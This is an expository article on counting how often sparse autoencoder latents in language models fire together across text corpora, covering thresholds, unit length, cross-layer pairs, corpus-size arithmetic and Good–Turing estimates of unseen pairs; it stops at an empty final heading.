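# Co-occurrence statistics of sparse autoencoder latents across large text corpora

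## What sparse autoencoder latents are and how joint firing is counted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a language model to describe the model's internal state as a short list of active items from a large dictionary, whose items are called latents. Most work on SAEs examines latents one at a time to find the text on which each becomes active. Co-occurrence statistics measure how often two or more latents are active together across a corpus, which may run to tens of millions of words. Researchers use them to find which latents form groups and which are rarely active together.

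### From text to latents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer produces an activation vector, a list of numbers that holds what the model has computed so far about that token in its context. The list has 1,280 entries in OpenAI's GPT-2 large and 3,584 in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) researchers usually work on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer takes its input from and adds its output to.

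The individual entries of an activation vector are hard to interpret. SAEs rely on a hypothesis about how the vector as a whole represents meaning, which *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) breaks into four assumptions. First, the network computes many features of its input, such as whether the text is French or the token names a weekday. Second, each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors. Third, the vector for a token is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by a coefficient. Fourth, the coefficients are sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are zero on any one token. If these assumptions are roughly right, it should be possible to recover the directions from enough activation vectors, even when there are far more directions than entries in the vector.

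An SAE attempts the recovery in two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f with one number per latent:

f = σ(Ex + b)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from the list:

x̂ = Df + c

The matrices E and D and the vectors b and c are learned in training. The function σ sets most entries of the list to zero. Column i of D is the direction that latent i contributes, scaled by entry i of the list. If that entry is 3, the rebuilt vector contains three times column i. The columns of D together are called the dictionary, which can be very large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

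Older papers use "feature" both for a direction the SAE learns and for something the language model represents. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, calls the first a "latent" and the second a "feature". The distinction matters for co-occurrence because two latents may fire together for reasons that are specific to the SAE and correspond to nothing in the model.

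### How training sets the number of active latents

Training pushes the SAE to reconstruct x accurately while keeping few latents active. The number of latents active on a token is called L0, and researchers commonly control it in one of four ways.

The first SAEs for language models used a ReLU for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their training loss included an L1 penalty, the sum of all the activations in f multiplied by a coefficient. A larger coefficient gives a lower L0, but the exact L0 can't be known in advance. Gao and colleagues point out that L1 is also a poor substitute for L0, because it shrinks every positive activation toward zero as well as reducing how many there are. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes how scaling the encoder down and the decoder up by the same factor lowers the penalty without changing the output or which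 latents fire. Trainers usually prevent this by holding every column of D at length one.

A TopK SAE does not use the penalty. For each token, it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is k for every token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this constraint by keeping the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens. The average is still k per token, but the number varies between tokens. In the paper's plotted distribution, some tokens activate one latent and others more than 80.

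The JumpReLU SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues learns a separate threshold for each latent. It sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Training penalizes L0 directly, but L0 is a count that changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate gradient around each threshold. As with an L1 penalty, the final L0 depends on a penalty coefficient, so reaching a particular value means training several SAEs and picking one. The Gemma Scope release therefore offers each SAE at several widely spaced levels of sparsity. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at about 16,000 latents, the mean L0 ranges from 22 to 445.

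A reported L0 applies to every token only in a plain TopK SAE. In other SAEs, it is a mean over tokens, and tokens with many active latents contribute disproportionately many pairs.

### Why pairs matter

Examining latents one at a time can miss what they do in combination. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom give an example from the first layer of GPT-2 small in a December 2024 post on LessWrong. Eight latents there respond to days of the week. Seven match one day each, and the eighth, viewed alone, looks like a second latent for Tuesday. When they looked at which latents fire together, they found that the eighth fires alongside all the other day latents, on tokens where the day's name has no space in front of it. Its top examples alone seem unlikely to have revealed this. Single labels are still useful, since Clarke and colleagues also found that most latents in such clusters (groups with strong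 co-occurrence) make sense on their own.

### From activations to a table of pair counts

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, write out the counting recipe in full, and in outline everyone uses the same one. Choose a threshold, and treat a latent as firing on a token if its activation exceeds it. Build a matrix X with one row per token and one column per latent, and put a 1 where the latent fires and a 0 where it doesn't. Then compute

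C = XᵀX

Entry (i, j) of C is the number of tokens on which latents i and j both fire. It equals the sum, over all tokens, of the product of the two latents' entries, which is 1 when both fire and 0 otherwise. Diagonal entry (i, i) is the number of tokens on which latent i fires.

Take a dictionary of six latents and a corpus of three tokens. The first token activates latents 1, 2 and 3, the second activates 1, 2 and 4, and the third activates 1, 5 and 6. X looks like this:

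| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Latent 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

And C, which is symmetric, looks like this:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Latent 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latent 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
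| Latent 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Latent 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each token holds 3 pairs, so the three tokens contain 9 joint firings. These cover 8 distinct pairs, because latents 1 and 2 fire together twice. Six latents allow 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, so 7 never occur. Latent 1 belongs to 5 of the 8 distinct pairs simply because it fires on every token. Latents 3 and 4 never fire together, which may be because they exclude each other or because three tokens are too few to show a joint firing.

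C is enormous for real dictionaries. A dictionary with 20,480 latents has about 209 million pairs. But C for a whole corpus is the sum of the C matrices for its parts, so a program can process the text in batches and keep only the running total. Clarke and colleagues processed about 2 million tokens this way, in batches of 4,096. C and the number of rows in X are enough to compute any of the five association measures that Li and colleagues compared, including the Jaccard similarity and the phi coefficient.

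Some columns of X may be entirely zero because their latents never fire. Gao and colleagues define a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90 per cent of a dictionary's latents die during training; with countermeasures, 7 per cent were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE. When 90 per cent of latents are dead, only about one pair in a hundred consists of two live latents. The total number of possible pairs, which includes pairs with dead latents, can therefore be a bad denominator.

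### Choosing the threshold

The obvious threshold is zero, which counts any positive activation. That is defensible for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, which have already removed weak activations, but plain ReLU SAEs keep them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that when a feature is absent from the text, the encoder's value for it tends to be low but is not always negative, and ReLU passes every positive value through. Each of these false positives adds a joint firing with every other latent active on the token. Gao and colleagues found some evidence of this problem. They generated simple token-pattern explanations for latents, and at similar L0 these patterns covered over 1.5 times as large a share of a latent's activations in TopK SAEs as in ReLU SAEs, with only slightly worse precision.

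Clarke and colleagues, whose GPT-2 small SAEs use a standard ReLU, therefore count a latent as firing only when its activation is above 1.5, "to reduce noise". Li and colleagues, working on Gemma 2 2B, use a cutoff of 1. If latent 3 in the toy corpus had an activation of 1.2 on the first token, a cutoff of 1 would change nothing, but with a cutoff of 1.5 latent 3 would never fire. Its column in X would then be empty, and the corpus would have 6 distinct pairs instead of 8.

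Neither number carries over to other SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues note that raw activation vectors can differ in size by multiple orders of magnitude between layers and between sites within a layer. Their finished SAEs take these raw vectors as input, so an activation of 1 may be strong in one SAE and negligible in another. Even within one SAE, a single cutoff removes most firings of a latent that typically activates at around 1 but almost none of a latent that typically activates at 50. Winnicki and colleagues avoid this by setting each latent's threshold from the distribution of its own scores over the corpus, with safeguards for rare latents.

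With BatchTopK, whether a latent fires on a token depends on which other tokens are in the batch. Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens, so that four activations survive. The first token has activations of 6, 5 and 4. If the other token has only 3 and 2, the survivors are 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the first token has three active latents, which form three pairs. If the other token instead has 9, 8 and 7, the survivors are 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the first token has one active latent and no pairs, even though its text and the SAE are unchanged.

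Bussmann and colleagues remove the dependence after training by using one threshold for the entire dictionary, which is the smallest surviving activation in a batch, averaged over a number of batches. To make pair counts reproducible, Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, set a separate threshold for each latent. He ran BatchTopK over 5 million tokens, recorded how often each latent fired, and chose the threshold that most closely reproduced that rate. He then froze the thresholds and counted pairs on 35 million new tokens. Matching each latent's rate seems the better choice for counting pairs, since how often two latents fire together by chance depends on how often each of them fires.

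### Special tokens

Language model inputs include special tokens that are not part of the text, such as those that mark the beginning and end of a sequence and the padding that fills up short sequences. These tokens can dominate the co-occurrence counts. In Gemma 2 2B, Clarke and colleagues found that latents firing on the beginning-of-sequence token co-occurred so strongly that the clustering procedure chose a very high cutoff for link strength. They therefore excluded all three kinds of special token from the Gemma counts. The GPT-2 small data did not have this problem because it already lacked the beginning-of-sequence token.

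If every sequence starts with the same special token, and each token can draw only on earlier ones, that first token has the same activation vector every time and the same latents fire on it. In a corpus cut into sequences of 128 tokens, every pair of those latents therefore gains one joint firing per sequence, regardless of the text. Lieberum and colleagues excluded special tokens from the training data for the Gemma Scope SAEs, so those SAEs never learned to reconstruct activations on these tokens. They also exclude them when reporting L0 and firing frequencies, so pair counts that include special tokens cover a different set of tokens from the published L0.

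In the BatchTopK SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues, however, the beginning-of-sequence token activates very few latents, which produces a visible peak at the low end of the distribution of active latents per token. Including the token for these SAEs would mostly lower the average number of pairs per token.

### How much text counts as "together"

Instead of a token, each row of X can represent a sentence, a block of fixed length or a document, with a 1 for each latent that fires at least once in it. Winnicki and colleagues start with sentences. They score each latent by its strongest activation on any token in the sentence, excluding special tokens, and count it as present if the score exceeds that latent's threshold. A latent is present in a paragraph if it is present in any of the paragraph's sentences, and they extend this rule to the subchapters and chapters of a biology textbook. Li and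 colleagues use blocks of 256 tokens because they wanted to find latents that tend to fire in the same document, and a single token is too small a unit for that. They took at most four blocks from each of 50,000 documents, which reduces up to 51 million tokens to at most 200,000 rows.

In the toy corpus, if the first two tokens form one sentence and the third forms another, the first sentence contains latents 1, 2, 3 and 4. Counting by sentence raises the number of distinct pairs from 8 to 9, because latents 3 and 4 fire in the same sentence but never on the same token. The count for latents 1 and 2 falls from 2 to 1, because the two tokens on which they both fire are now in one row. If all three tokens are treated as a single document, all 15 pairs occur exactly once, so the table no longer distinguishes between pairs.

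In general, when small units nest inside large ones, lengthening the unit can add distinct pairs but never remove them, and it can lower the count for a pair that often fired together in the smaller units. Even a sentence can contain a great many pairs, since Winnicki and colleagues remark that a single one can activate thousands of latents across the residual stream. The length of the unit also changes what a joint firing means. Two latents that fire on the same token both contribute to rebuilding one activation vector, while two latents in the same 256-token block may fire at opposite ends of it and have only the subject of the text in common.

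Researchers also differ on which latents they include as columns in X. Clarke and colleagues count over the full dictionary and delete weak links afterwards. Winnicki and colleagues first discard latents that track punctuation, formatting or general textbook prose, using a history and a geology textbook for contrast, and then count only among the remaining biology-related latents. This filtering removes many pairs, including many frequent ones.

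The set-ups below all count pairs within one layer.

| Source | Model and layer | Latents | A latent fires when | One row of X | Text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarke and colleagues | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 768 to 49,152 | activation exceeds 1.5 | token | about 2 million tokens |
| Li and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | about 16,000 | activation exceeds 1 | 256-token block | 50,000 documents |
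| Levinson | GPT-2 large, layer 20 | 20,480 | it passes a threshold matched to its BatchTopK rate | token | 35 million tokens |
| Winnicki and colleagues | Gemma 2, layer 20 | about 65,000 before filtering | it passes a threshold set from its own scores | sentence and larger units | one biology textbook |

The definition of joint firing differs in every row, so raw counts cannot be compared across rows.

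### Pairs across layers

The two latents can come from different SAEs. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) used one SAE for each layer of GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 latents, and compared every latent with every latent in the next layer over 10 million tokens. This replaces XᵀX with a product of two different matrices, one for the lower layer and one for the upper. Every cell in the resulting table is a separate pair, because the table isn't symmetric and has no diagonal of latents paired with themselves. There are about 604 million pairs between two adjacent layers, compared with 302 million within one layer, and more than 6 billion across all adjacent layers in the model.

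Because the lower layer is computed first, the direction of the relationship between two latents matters. Balcells and colleagues define sufficiency as the share of the lower latent's firings on which the upper one also fires, and necessity as the share of the upper latent's firings on which the lower one also fires. When an upper latent has high necessity with two lower latents, the relationship looks like a logical AND. For instance, one latent in layer 2 responds to mentions of Estonia. When it fires, two latents in layer 1, one for Baltic locations and one for names connected with Estonia, are each active at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

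Strongly correlated latents in different layers often represent the same feature, because the residual stream carries content forward and each layer's SAE learns it again. Balcells and colleagues traced a latent for panic through the first six layers, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 at every step. Such a high correlation within one layer would suggest that the dictionary holds a duplicate, but across layers it may only show that the feature hasn't changed. At a cutoff of 0.95, however, more than half of the latents in each layer had no counterpart in the next, and the share reached 80 per cent in the later layers.

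Cross-layer counts are still correlations, and two latents can fire together without one causing the other to fire. Winnicki and colleagues try to get closer to the mechanism by placing a transcoder between layers 20 and 21. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses its sparse latents to predict the upper layer's content from the lower layer's. They link a lower latent to an upper one only if both fire on the same token, a transcoder latent also fires there, and that transcoder latent's input and output directions align with the lower and upper latents, respectively. They estimate the strength of the link with a linear approximation, which they present as a readable proxy rather than a complete account of the computation.

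## How many pairs one token can hold and how many a corpus reveals

A token on which k latents fire holds k(k − 1)/2 pairs, because each latent pairs with the k − 1 others and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. Likewise, a dictionary of n latents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, usually far more than one token can hold. Levinson's SAE for GPT-2 large has 20,480 latents, which make about 210 million possible pairs. On an average token, 64 latents fire and make 2,016 pairs, or roughly one in 104,000 of those possible.

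The number of pairs per token grows with the square of L0. At the two ends of the Gemma Scope range given earlier, a token with 22 active latents holds 231 pairs and a token with 445 holds 98,790, so a 20-fold difference in L0 produces a more than 400-fold difference in pairs.

In a plain TopK SAE, every token has exactly k(k − 1)/2 pairs of active latents, provided the k largest activations are all positive, which Gao and colleagues found is almost always true. A corpus of N tokens therefore contains Nk(k − 1)/2 joint firings, and its content affects only how they divide among pairs. A varied corpus may spread them over many more pairs than a corpus of the same length on one subject, which may repeat the same few constantly.

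### When the number of active latents varies

For SAEs without a fixed L0, let L be the number of latents active on a token, with mean m and variance v. The token holds L(L − 1)/2 pairs, so the mean number of pairs is half of the mean of L² minus half of m. The mean of L² equals m² + v, by the definition of variance. Therefore

mean pairs per token = (m² − m + v)/2

If every token had the same L0, m, each would hold (m² − m)/2 pairs. Variation in L0 across tokens adds v/2 to the mean number of pairs, where v is the variance of L0. Suppose half of the tokens have 20 active latents and the other half have 108. The mean L0 is 64, as in Levinson's SAE, but the tokens hold 190 and 5,778 pairs respectively, for a mean of 2,984 instead of 2,016. The tokens with 108 active latents account for 97 per cent of all joint firings.

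A published mean L0 therefore gives only a lower limit on the mean number of pairs per token. Levinson used BatchTopK, which lets L0 vary between tokens, so 2,016 is a minimum for his SAE. If the standard deviation of L0 were 20, the mean would be 2,216 pairs.

The variation may follow a token's position in the text. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, and they suspect that the activations there contain more features. They also think that forcing every token to use exactly k latents is probably a mistake. If they are right about both, an SAE with a flexible L0 would have more pairs on tokens late in a passage, and a corpus cut into short sequences would contain fewer joint firings than the same text in long ones.

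### Triples and pairs across layers

A token with k active latents holds k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6 triples. When k is 64, that is 41,664 triples, about 20 times the number of pairs. A dictionary of 20,480 latents has 1.43 trillion possible triples, nearly 7,000 times the number of possible pairs. Each token therefore holds only about one in 34 million of the possible triples, a much smaller share than it holds of the possible pairs.

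If a token activates *a* latents in the lower of two adjacent layers and *b* in the upper one, it holds *ab* cross-layer pairs. The number of possible pairs is the product of the two dictionary sizes. With 64 active latents out of 20,480 in each layer, a token would hold 4,096 of about 419 million possible pairs.

When L0 varies across tokens in both layers, the mean number of cross-layer pairs per token is the product of the two mean L0 values plus the covariance between the layers' L0 values. A token that activates many latents in one layer quite likely activates many in the next, since most of the residual stream's content carries over. Multiplying two published mean L0 values would then also underestimate the mean number of pairs.

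### From one token to a corpus

Levinson counted pairs on 35 million tokens. At 2,016 pairs each, they contain at least 70.6 billion joint firings, or about 336 for every possible pair in the dictionary. This ratio is a quick test of whether a corpus is large enough to say anything about a typical pair. It reaches one when the number of tokens is

n(n − 1) / (k(k − 1)) ≈ (n/k)²

For Levinson's SAE, that takes only about 104,000 tokens. At a fixed L0, the number of tokens needed grows with the square of the dictionary size.

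Levinson's second experiment used Gemma 2 9B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. Each token holds 4,950 of the 2.15 billion possible pairs. To choose between training settings for this model, he scanned 5 million tokens, enough for an average of about 11.5 joint firings per possible pair. He calls the scan underpowered and warns of wide confidence intervals. He would have needed about 146 million tokens to match the ratio he had for GPT-2 large.

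The 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 has 128 trillion possible pairs, far more than either of these. They trained SAEs with k between 32 and 512, and the choice of k greatly changes the ratio, even over the 40 billion tokens they used to train the largest dictionary.

| SAE | Pairs per token | Possible pairs | Tokens | Joint firings per possible pair | Tokens for one joint firing per possible pair |
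| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 large, 20,480 latents, L0 of 64 | 2,016 | 210 million | 35 million | 336 | 104,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 65,536 latents, L0 of 100 | 4,950 | 2.15 billion | 5 million | 11.5 | 434,000 |
| GPT-4, 16 million latents, if k is 32 | 496 | 128 trillion | 40 billion | 0.16 | 258 billion |
| GPT-4, 16 million latents, if k is 128 | 8,128 | 128 trillion | 40 billion | 2.5 | 16 billion |
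| GPT-4, 16 million latents, if k is 512 | 130,816 | 128 trillion | 40 billion | 41 | 1 billion |

When a corpus produces fewer joint firings than there are possible pairs, the number of joint firings limits how many distinct pairs it can reveal. Running the GPT-4 dictionary with k = 128 over 35 million tokens would give about 284 billion joint firings, so at least 449 of every 450 possible pairs would be missing from the counts. When joint firings far outnumber possible pairs, the limit is the number of pairs in the dictionary, n(n − 1)/2. Dead latents lower that limit, by 13.5 per cent in the GPT-4 dictionary.

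The same limit applies to each latent. Every time a latent fires, k − 1 others fire with it, so a latent that fires F times can have at most F(k − 1) distinct partners. In Levinson's SAE, a latent needs at least 326 firings to co-occur with the whole dictionary, if L0 is constant across the tokens where it fires. In the GPT-4 dictionary, a latent that fires just often enough to count as alive, once in 10 million tokens, would fire 4,000 times in 40 billion tokens. With k = 128, it could co-occur with at most 508,000 others, or about 3 per cent of the dictionary.

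Larger dictionaries are trained on more text, but the number of possible pairs grows faster than the training corpus. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge on GPT-4 activations rises roughly as n to the power 0.65. Doubling the dictionary thus requires about 1.6 times as many training tokens, while the number of possible pairs rises fourfold. At a fixed k, the average number of joint firings per possible pair in the training corpus falls by about 60 per cent with each doubling.

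Even a corpus with ample data on pairs of latents has little data on each larger group. Levinson's 35 million tokens contain about 1.46 trillion occurrences of triples, or roughly one per possible triple on average. For groups of four latents, there is one occurrence for every 330 possible groups. This is a good reason to build larger groups from pair counts, as clustering does, rather than count every combination directly.

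A typical pair may have far fewer joint firings than the average of 336. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists counts for pairs of latents in layer 3 of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, presumably of the tokens on which both latents are active. The median is 3 and the mean is 179. In its second set of counts, the median is 2 and the mean is 63. If these are counts of joint firings, a small minority of pairs accounts for most of them, and the ratio in the table above is a poor estimate for the rest.

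### How the number of distinct pairs grows

Let pᵢⱼ be the share of tokens on which latents i and j fire together. If the tokens are independent draws from the same kind of text, the probability that N of them contain no joint firing of the pair is (1 − pᵢⱼ)ᴺ. The probability of at least one is 1 minus that. Adding up over all pairs gives the expected number of distinct pairs:

D(N) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢⱼ)ᴺ]

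The pairs on one token depend on each other, since a token on which latents 1, 2 and 3 are active always contains all three of their pairs. This doesn't affect the formula, because expected values add even when events are dependent.

The curve is steepest at the start because every pair on the first token is new, 2,016 pairs on average in the GPT-2 large example. After N tokens, the expected number of new pairs on the next one is Σ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)ᴺ, which falls as N grows because more of the pairs have already appeared. The curve eventually levels off at the number of pairs that can fire together. This may be well below n(n − 1)/2 if some latents are dead or some features exclude each other.

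How soon the number of distinct pairs observed levels off depends on how much their rates differ. A pair with rate p takes about 1/p tokens to appear, so a corpus of N tokens contains most pairs with rates well above 1/N and few with rates well below it. The next table compares three hypothetical cases, using Levinson's dictionary size and a constant L0 of 64. In the first, all 210 million pairs have the same rate. In the second and third, 1 per cent of the pairs account for 90 and 99.9 per cent of the joint firings respectively, and the remaining pairs share the rest equally.

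| Tokens | Distinct pairs seen, equal rates | 1% of pairs get 90% | 1% of pairs get 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 9% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 62% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 63% | 2.0% |
| 10 million | all | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 35 million | all | all | 30% |

With equal rates, the expected number of unseen pairs falls to about one by 2 million tokens. In the most uneven case, 70 per cent of the pairs are still unseen after 35 million tokens, even though the total number of joint firings is the same.

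The last column also shows why a flat stretch in the curve is weak evidence that the count is nearly complete. Between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, the share of pairs seen hardly changes, because the common pairs have all appeared and very few of the rare ones have. A researcher who stopped there might conclude that 99 per cent of the pairs never fire together, although in this example they all eventually do. Real dictionaries have a wide range of rates instead of just two, since a few latents fire very often and most fire rarely, so their curves should bend gradually and keep rising for a long time.

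### Measured coverage in GPT-2 small

Balcells and colleagues made an early measurement of this kind in 2024, on the roughly 6 billion pairs of latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small. They used samples of 500,000 to 20 million tokens from the Pile, a mixed text collection, and recorded the share of pairs that "never" fired together. They counted ten joint firings or fewer as "never" because they didn't trust correlations based on so few. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96 per cent of pairs "never" fired together in 2 million tokens, and 86 per cent in 10 million.

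These percentages are upper limits on the share of pairs that never fired together, and the true share could be much lower. A pair with seven joint firings counts as a distinct pair in the growth curve, but Balcells and colleagues group it with the pairs that never fired together. Their rule for firing also affects the result. In analyses that need a yes-or-no record, they treat a latent as active only when its activation reaches 20 per cent of its maximum. If they applied the same rule here, it would have removed many weak firings and the joint firings that included them.

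The two figures give a rough idea of how the rates are spread. To pass ten joint firings, a pair needs a rate of about 5 per million tokens in a corpus of 2 million tokens, and about 1 per million in a corpus of 10 million. So at most about 4 per cent of the pairs between layers 4 and 5 fire together more than 5 times per million tokens, at least another 10 per cent do so between 1 and 5 times, and 86 per cent do so less often than that. If all the pairs had similar rates, nearly all of them would have passed ten joint firings at about the same corpus size.

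To decide how much text they needed, Balcells and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation for every pair of latents, once on 10 million tokens and once on 100 million. This correlation measures how closely two latents' activations rise and fall together. The average absolute difference between the two sets of correlations was 0.00019, and their undefined entries overlapped by 97.7 per cent. They concluded that the extra text made a negligible difference and used 10 million tokens throughout.

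The small average difference is good evidence that 10 million tokens are enough for their main purpose, finding strongly correlated latents. They set every similarity below 0.1 to zero before building their graph, so small errors near zero don't matter. But the small difference is poor evidence that they had found most of the distinct pairs. Suppose two latents each fire on one token in 10,000, and never fire together in 10 million tokens but do so five times in 100 million. If their activations are simply on or off, the longer corpus reveals a new distinct pair but changes their correlation only from about −0.0001 to 0.0004. An average over hundreds of millions of near-zero values could also hide sizeable errors in a few strong correlations.

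The overlap in undefined entries is harder to interpret. Balcells and colleagues take an undefined entry to mean that the pair never fired together. But the Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two activations divided by the product of their standard deviations, so two latents that both fire, but never together, have a defined correlation just below zero. The correlation is undefined only when one latent's activation never varies, which in practice means that it never fires. Unless their program handled pairs without joint firings differently, the 97.7 per cent overlap probably means that the latents that never fired were mostly the same in both corpora. In that case, we can't use it to infer how many new pairs appeared between 10 and 100 million tokens.

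### What an unseen pair implies

If two latents fire together on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that they never do so in N independent tokens is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−Np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when Np is about 3. So if a pair is absent from N tokens, its rate is below about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is one joint firing per 3.3 million tokens for a sample of 10 million tokens, and one per 12 million for a sample of 35 million.

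Whether such a limit is informative depends on how often each latent fires. In Levinson's SAE, the average latent fires on one token in 320. Two unrelated latents at that frequency would fire together on about one token in 100,000, or about 340 times in his corpus of 35 million tokens. If they never do, they are not firing independently. In a 16-million-latent dictionary with k = 128, the average latent fires on one token in 125,000, and two unrelated latents would fire together about once in 16 billion tokens. We would therefore expect to find no co-occurrences in 35 million tokens, whether or not the two latents are related.

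The 95 per cent also applies only to a single pair that the researcher chose before looking at the counts. Among 210 million pairs, some will be missing by chance. If 100 million of them had a rate of exactly 3/N, about 5 million would be unseen. Being 95 per cent confident about every unseen pair in Levinson's dictionary at once requires making the chance of missing any given pair 210 million times smaller. This raises the limit from 3/N to about 22/N, or one joint firing per 1.6 million tokens in his corpus. The limit is still fairly tight because the chance of missing a pair falls exponentially as its rate rises.

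A conditional version is often more useful. If latent i fires on F tokens and latent j fires on none of them, then j fires on less than about 3/F of the tokens where i fires, again with 95 per cent confidence. For F = 3,000, that limit is about 0.1 per cent. It depends on how often i fires and not directly on the size of the corpus, and it can rule out a close relationship between two rare latents even when the overall limit of 3/N is too loose to be useful.

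### Pairs that never fire together in very large dictionaries

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, looked for connected latents that never fire together in one of Anthropic's largest dictionaries. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from one layer and help to predict the output of the multilayer perceptrons (the components that process each token separately) in that layer and all later ones. They sampled 1,000 latents, evenly across layers, from those that are active on addition problems and appear in their simplified diagrams of how the model solves them. They then checked every connection into or out of these latents and found many whose two ends never fired together in about 150 million tokens.

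Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, attribute this finding to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, but the conclusion in the *Circuit Tracing* appendix they cite is about 18L, an 18-layer research model. The difference barely affects the count, because both models' dictionaries are so large that most pairs must go unseen in a corpus of this length.

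The largest transcoder for 18L has 10 million latents and a mean L0 of 88, counted over all layers. If exactly 88 latents fired on every token, each token would hold 3,828 of the 50 trillion possible pairs. If Ameisen and colleagues used this transcoder, 150 million tokens could contain only about 1 per cent of the possible pairs, even if no pair repeated. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents and a mean L0 of 235, and the limit for the same corpus is also about 1 per cent. Even the 16 billion tokens on which they trained the Haiku transcoder contain only about one joint firing per possible pair on average. The true limits are somewhat higher, because the 1,000 sampled latents may fire more often than average and L0 surely varies. Still, the size of the dictionary is enough to explain why many pairs never fire together.

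Ameisen and colleagues compared latents' joint firings with their virtual weights, which measure the direct linear effect of one latent on another and can be calculated without any text. Among the smallest weights, often fewer than 10 per cent connected latents that ever fired together. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected latents that never did. A large positive weight pushes the second latent to fire whenever the first does, so one would expect the two to fire together if the connection had a real role.

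The conditional limit helps to judge how surprising this is. A latent of average frequency in the 10-million-latent transcoder fires on about 1,300 of 150 million tokens. If a supposed partner is absent from all of them, it accompanies the latent less than about 0.2 per cent of the time. That is hard to reconcile with a strong and regular influence, though the connection might still matter in some rare context. For a latent that fired only ten times, the limit would be close to 30 per cent, and the absence would be weak evidence. Ameisen and colleagues say that the sample may have missed crucial tokens, and call the evidence suggestive of interference, meaning weights that serve no useful function.

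If one latent strongly suppresses another through a negative weight, the two may never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues found that large negative weights were noticeably rarer among pairs that fired together than among all pairs, and they point out that this would happen even without any interference. So a pair's absence from the co-occurrence counts doesn't by itself show that the two latents have no effect on each other.

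### Estimating how many new pairs the next token will bring

The 3/N limit concerns individual pairs. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, concerns all the unseen pairs together. If f₁ is the number of pairs with exactly one joint firing in N tokens, the estimate of the number of new pairs on the next token is

f₁ / N

A pair fires together exactly once in N tokens with probability Npᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)ᴺ⁻¹, since the joint firing can be on any of the N tokens and must not occur on the other N − 1. Summing over pairs and dividing by N gives Σ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)ᴺ⁻¹. From the growth curve, this is the expected number of new pairs on token N, which for a large corpus is almost the same as the expected number on token N + 1.

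In the earlier toy corpus of three tokens, 7 distinct pairs occur exactly once. The estimate is 7/3, so about 2.3 of the 3 pairs on a fourth token should be new. Three tokens are too few to trust this estimate, but the high figure correctly indicates that the count is far from complete.

The estimate also bounds how many new pairs a longer corpus would add. Since the growth curve only becomes flatter, another N tokens should add at most about f₁ new pairs. A closer estimate is f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − …, where f₂ is the number of pairs seen exactly twice, f₃ the number seen exactly three times, and so on. A researcher can therefore use a table of pair counts to decide whether doubling the corpus is worth the computing time.

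The Good–Turing estimate helps distinguish two kinds of coverage: the share of possible pairs that a corpus has revealed, and the share of joint firings in new text that belong to those pairs. In the most uneven of the three imaginary cases above, 35 million tokens leave 70 per cent of the pairs unseen, but the unseen pairs are so rare that the next token would bring only about 1.4 new ones among its 2,016. More than 99.9 per cent of the joint firings in new text would therefore belong to pairs already seen. This corpus is more than adequate for describing what usually happens in a model, but much too small for compiling a complete list of pairs or claiming that a particular pair never occurs.

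### Correlated tokens and new kinds of text

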